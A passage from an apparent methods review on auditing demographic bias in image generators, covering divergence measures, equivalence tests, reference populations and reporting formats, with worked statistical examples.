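This argument concerns American government bodies. It doesn't stop a company from choosing its own target, and it doesn't directly apply to other countries. It relies on decisions about university admissions, online platforms and similar matters, so a court could reach a different view about image generators. The method also still requires choosing a reference, as the team acknowledges. Distance from the census measures how well a generator matches the census, but someone has to decide whether it should. For example, about 5%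 of American lawyers are Black, and a school might reasonably want its pictures of lawyers to show a higher share.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The emotion audit used two other measures of distance. It covered four Western and four Chinese generators, with 1,000 faces from each for a neutral prompt and for each of six emotions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

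KL(P‖Q) = sum of P(i) × log[P(i) ÷ Q(i)],

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of category i. It is zero if the distributions are identical. With P as the gender shares for "angry" (95.43% men) and Q as those for the neutral prompt (57.55% men), and logarithms to base 2,

KL = 0.9543 × log₂(0.9543 ÷ 0.5755) + 0.0457 × log₂(0.0457 ÷ 0.4245) = 0.696 − 0.147 = 0.549.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.945, so a report has to specify the direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

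JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Here M is 76.49% men and 23.51% women. The two KL terms are 0.197 and 0.126, so JS, their average, is 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. The total variation distance for the same pair is 0.379, or 38 percentage points, which is much easier to explain to readers.

KL is infinite when Q has no images in a category that exists in P, because the formula divides by zero. The generator SANA produced no Black faces for the neutral prompt, yet the audit reports its KL from the world's racial mix as 5.07, so a small number must have replaced the zero. The result depends heavily on that number. JS, which was 0.30 for the same comparison, stays finite without any substitution.

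The JS value also depends on the base of the logarithm. For "angry", it would be 0.112 with natural logarithms instead of 0.161 with base 2. The audit's published values are consistent with natural logarithms where it compares generators with the world population, and with base 2 where it compares Western generators with Chinese ones, so readers shouldn't compare the two sets directly.

The audit called a JS above 0.05 practically significant. When it compared the joint distribution of gender, race and age for each emotion with the neutral prompt, 45 of the 48 results passed this cut-off. But so did most comparisons between "sad" and "unhappy":

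| Generator | "Sad" and neutral | "Sad" and "unhappy" |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Proteus | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| SANA | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average of all eight | 0.19 | 0.12 |

On the first three generators, replacing "sad" with a near-synonym changed the people in the images more than adding "sad" to the neutral prompt did. With this many images, chance alone would produce a JS of only about 0.01. Most of the difference was in age, and the gender and race shares were nearly the same for both words. The audit concluded that its findings were not sensitive to this choice of word, which is fair for the direction of the shifts but not for their size. Differences between synonyms would be a better benchmark for the effect of an emotion than a fixed cut-off of 0.05.

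The audit also shows which results hold when the reference population changes. Western generators over-represented white people less relative to the populations of the United States and Europe than relative to the world population. Young adults were over-represented relative to every reference, and people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces on six of the eight generators. The world's racial mix is only a rough estimate, because for most countries the audit assigned the whole population to one racial group.

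References for combinations of traits need even more assumptions. The audit multiplied the world shares of people under 40 (62.7%), women (49.7%) and Black people (16.9%) to estimate that Black women under 40 should make up 5.27% of faces. This assumes the three traits are independent, but Sub-Saharan Africa has a younger population than the world as a whole, so the true share is probably higher.

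The Chinese generator Wan2.1 was the only one whose share of young Black women, 6.4%, exceeded the world reference. That share was still below the 9.3% we would expect from Wan2.1's own shares of young, female and Black faces if the three traits were independent.

### Targets and decision rules

Smith and colleagues distinguish between target fairness and threshold fairness. An audit of target fairness measures the distance from an ideal, such as equal shares. Threshold fairness adds a rule for deciding how much distance is acceptable, preferably one that allows for uncertainty in the estimate. Most of the work they surveyed sets only a target. This is enough for exploring a generator's behaviour or comparing several generators, but they argue that anyone who certifies a generator, approves it for use or claims to have made it fair needs to choose a threshold in advance.

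Without a decision rule, researchers can present any reduction in a gap as success. A tolerance band is part of such a rule. Naik and Nushi, for example, found that only eight of 43 occupations came within 5% of American workforce figures. A full rule would also specify how many occupations have to fall within the band and how certain the auditor has to be about each.

If the concern is stereotyping, the rule should apply to the conditional shares, not the marginal one.

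### Testing whether a share is close enough

A non-significant difference doesn't show that a generator meets a target. In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes that the generator misses the target unless there is strong enough evidence that it meets it. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points either side of 50%, and tests both the claim that the true share is 45% or less and the claim that it is 55% or more. The generator passes only if the auditor can reject both claims.

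Suppose 52 of 100 images show women. The standard error is 5.0 points, so the observed share is 1.40 standard errors above 45% and 0.60 below 55%. The one-sided p-values are 0.08 and 0.27. Neither is below 0.05, so the audit hasn't shown that the share is within five points of 50%, even though the ordinary test finds no significant difference from 50% (p = 0.69).

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the tolerance gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is run at the 5% significance level.

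| Women | Images | Share | 90% interval | Ordinary test against 50% | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 100 | 52% | 43.8% to 60.2% | p = 0.69 | Not shown |
| 520 | 1,000 | 52% | 49.4% to 54.6% | p = 0.21 | Yes |
| 540 | 1,000 | 54% | 51.4% to 56.6% | p = 0.01 | Not shown |
| 5,200 | 10,000 | 52% | 51.2% to 52.8% | p = 0.00006 | Yes |

The last row differs significantly from 50% and still passes, because the difference is real but smaller than the tolerance.

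If the observed share is exactly 50%, the number of images needed is

(1.645 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 271.

A stricter rule based on the 95% interval would need 385 images. If the observed share is 52%, the 90% rule needs about 750, because the interval is closer to one limit of the accepted range. Auditors should allow for such deviations when choosing a sample size. Even when the true share is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of passing the 90% rule requires about 860 images.

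These figures assume that the images are independent. If images from the same template have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the audit would need at least 28 templates to reach an effective sample of 271. If every prompt must pass, a perfectly balanced generator with an 80% chance of passing each of 40 occupations would pass all 40 only about once in 7,500 audits.

In the critical-care study, Stable Diffusion's share of women (60.3%) did not differ significantly from the share among trainees (65.2%), but its 90% interval runs from 55.7% to 65.0%. The true share could be more than nine points below the trainees', so this result likewise doesn't show a match.

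Choosing the tolerance requires a judgement about consequences. Five points might be strict for a tool that illustrates children's stories but lax for one that produces police sketches.

### Prompts that leave no choice

A target can also do damage if it applies to every prompt. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically false pictures. Richter and colleagues cite images of indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms, and describe Google's approach as a policy of over-representing women and minorities.

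An audit against equal shares could miss such a failure. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often for every prompt, and the audit covers 90 occupations and ten historical groups whose members were all men. The marginal share and every conditional share are then 50% women, so the generator passes every test of balance, even though half the people in its pictures of the historical groups are women who should be men.

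A demographic target should therefore cover only prompts that leave the trait open. Prompts that determine the trait, either explicitly ("a female surgeon") or through history, need a test of accuracy instead. The auditor can sort the prompts into these two groups before generating any images. Some are hard to place, such as "an American president", which could mean one of the past presidents, who were all men, or a fictional one. It is best to report such prompts separately.

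### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the main results and judge them against a different reference. The table shows what this requires, using the gender results for Stable Diffusion 3.0 from the critical-care study:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator, version and dates | Stable Diffusion 3.0, 20 July to 16 August 2024 |
| Prompts and weights | One adult and one paediatric prompt, equally weighted |
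| Counts per cell | Adult: 59 women, 241 men. Paediatric: 181 women, 119 men |
| Conditional distributions | 19.7% and 60.3% women |
| Marginal distribution | 40.0% women |
| Effect size with interval | 40.7 points (33.5 to 47.8); Cohen's h = 0.86 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Labelling | Two reviewers; kappa 0.76 for adult images, 0.87 for paediatric |
| Number of comparisons | 32 tests across the study, so a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016 |
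| Reference and tolerance | Attending physicians and trainees; no tolerance |

Stable Diffusion's share of women in adult care was below that of attending physicians (p = 0.003), but this difference would not pass the Bonferroni threshold for the number of comparisons in the study. Kappa measures only how well the reviewers agreed, so a full report would add error rates for each prompt where the auditor can estimate them. It would also include the seeds and settings, the refusals and unlabelled images for each prompt, and the features that showed little effect.

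Details like seeds are easy to misreport. The emotion audit states in one passage that all experiments used a fixed seed of 1024 and in another that the team fixed no seed.

*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different format for audits of gender bias, called THUMB cards. Each card has five parts: where people will use the generator, how bias might appear there, an example of the harm, the harms to investigate, and the measurements to make. Three sample cards follow the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. Police sketches are high-risk, public communication in media and health is limited-risk, and educational and creative images are minimal-risk.

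Under the cards, riskier uses need more evidence. A count of men and women over relevant prompts may be enough to start with for classroom pictures. For police sketches, Luna and colleagues recommend combining gender counts, similarity scores and tests of how the images perform in use. They also want the auditor to document the generation settings and the labeller's known weaknesses, and to check the results across seeds and wordings.

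Unlike a table of results, a card explains why the auditor chose particular tests and what harm they might reveal. But none of its five parts requires counts for each prompt, confidence intervals or the number of comparisons, so a completed card could still contain a striking percentage that readers can't check. The two formats work well together, with the auditor writing the card before the audit and filling in the table afterwards. Luna and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with working auditors, so it is unclear whether the cards improve audits.
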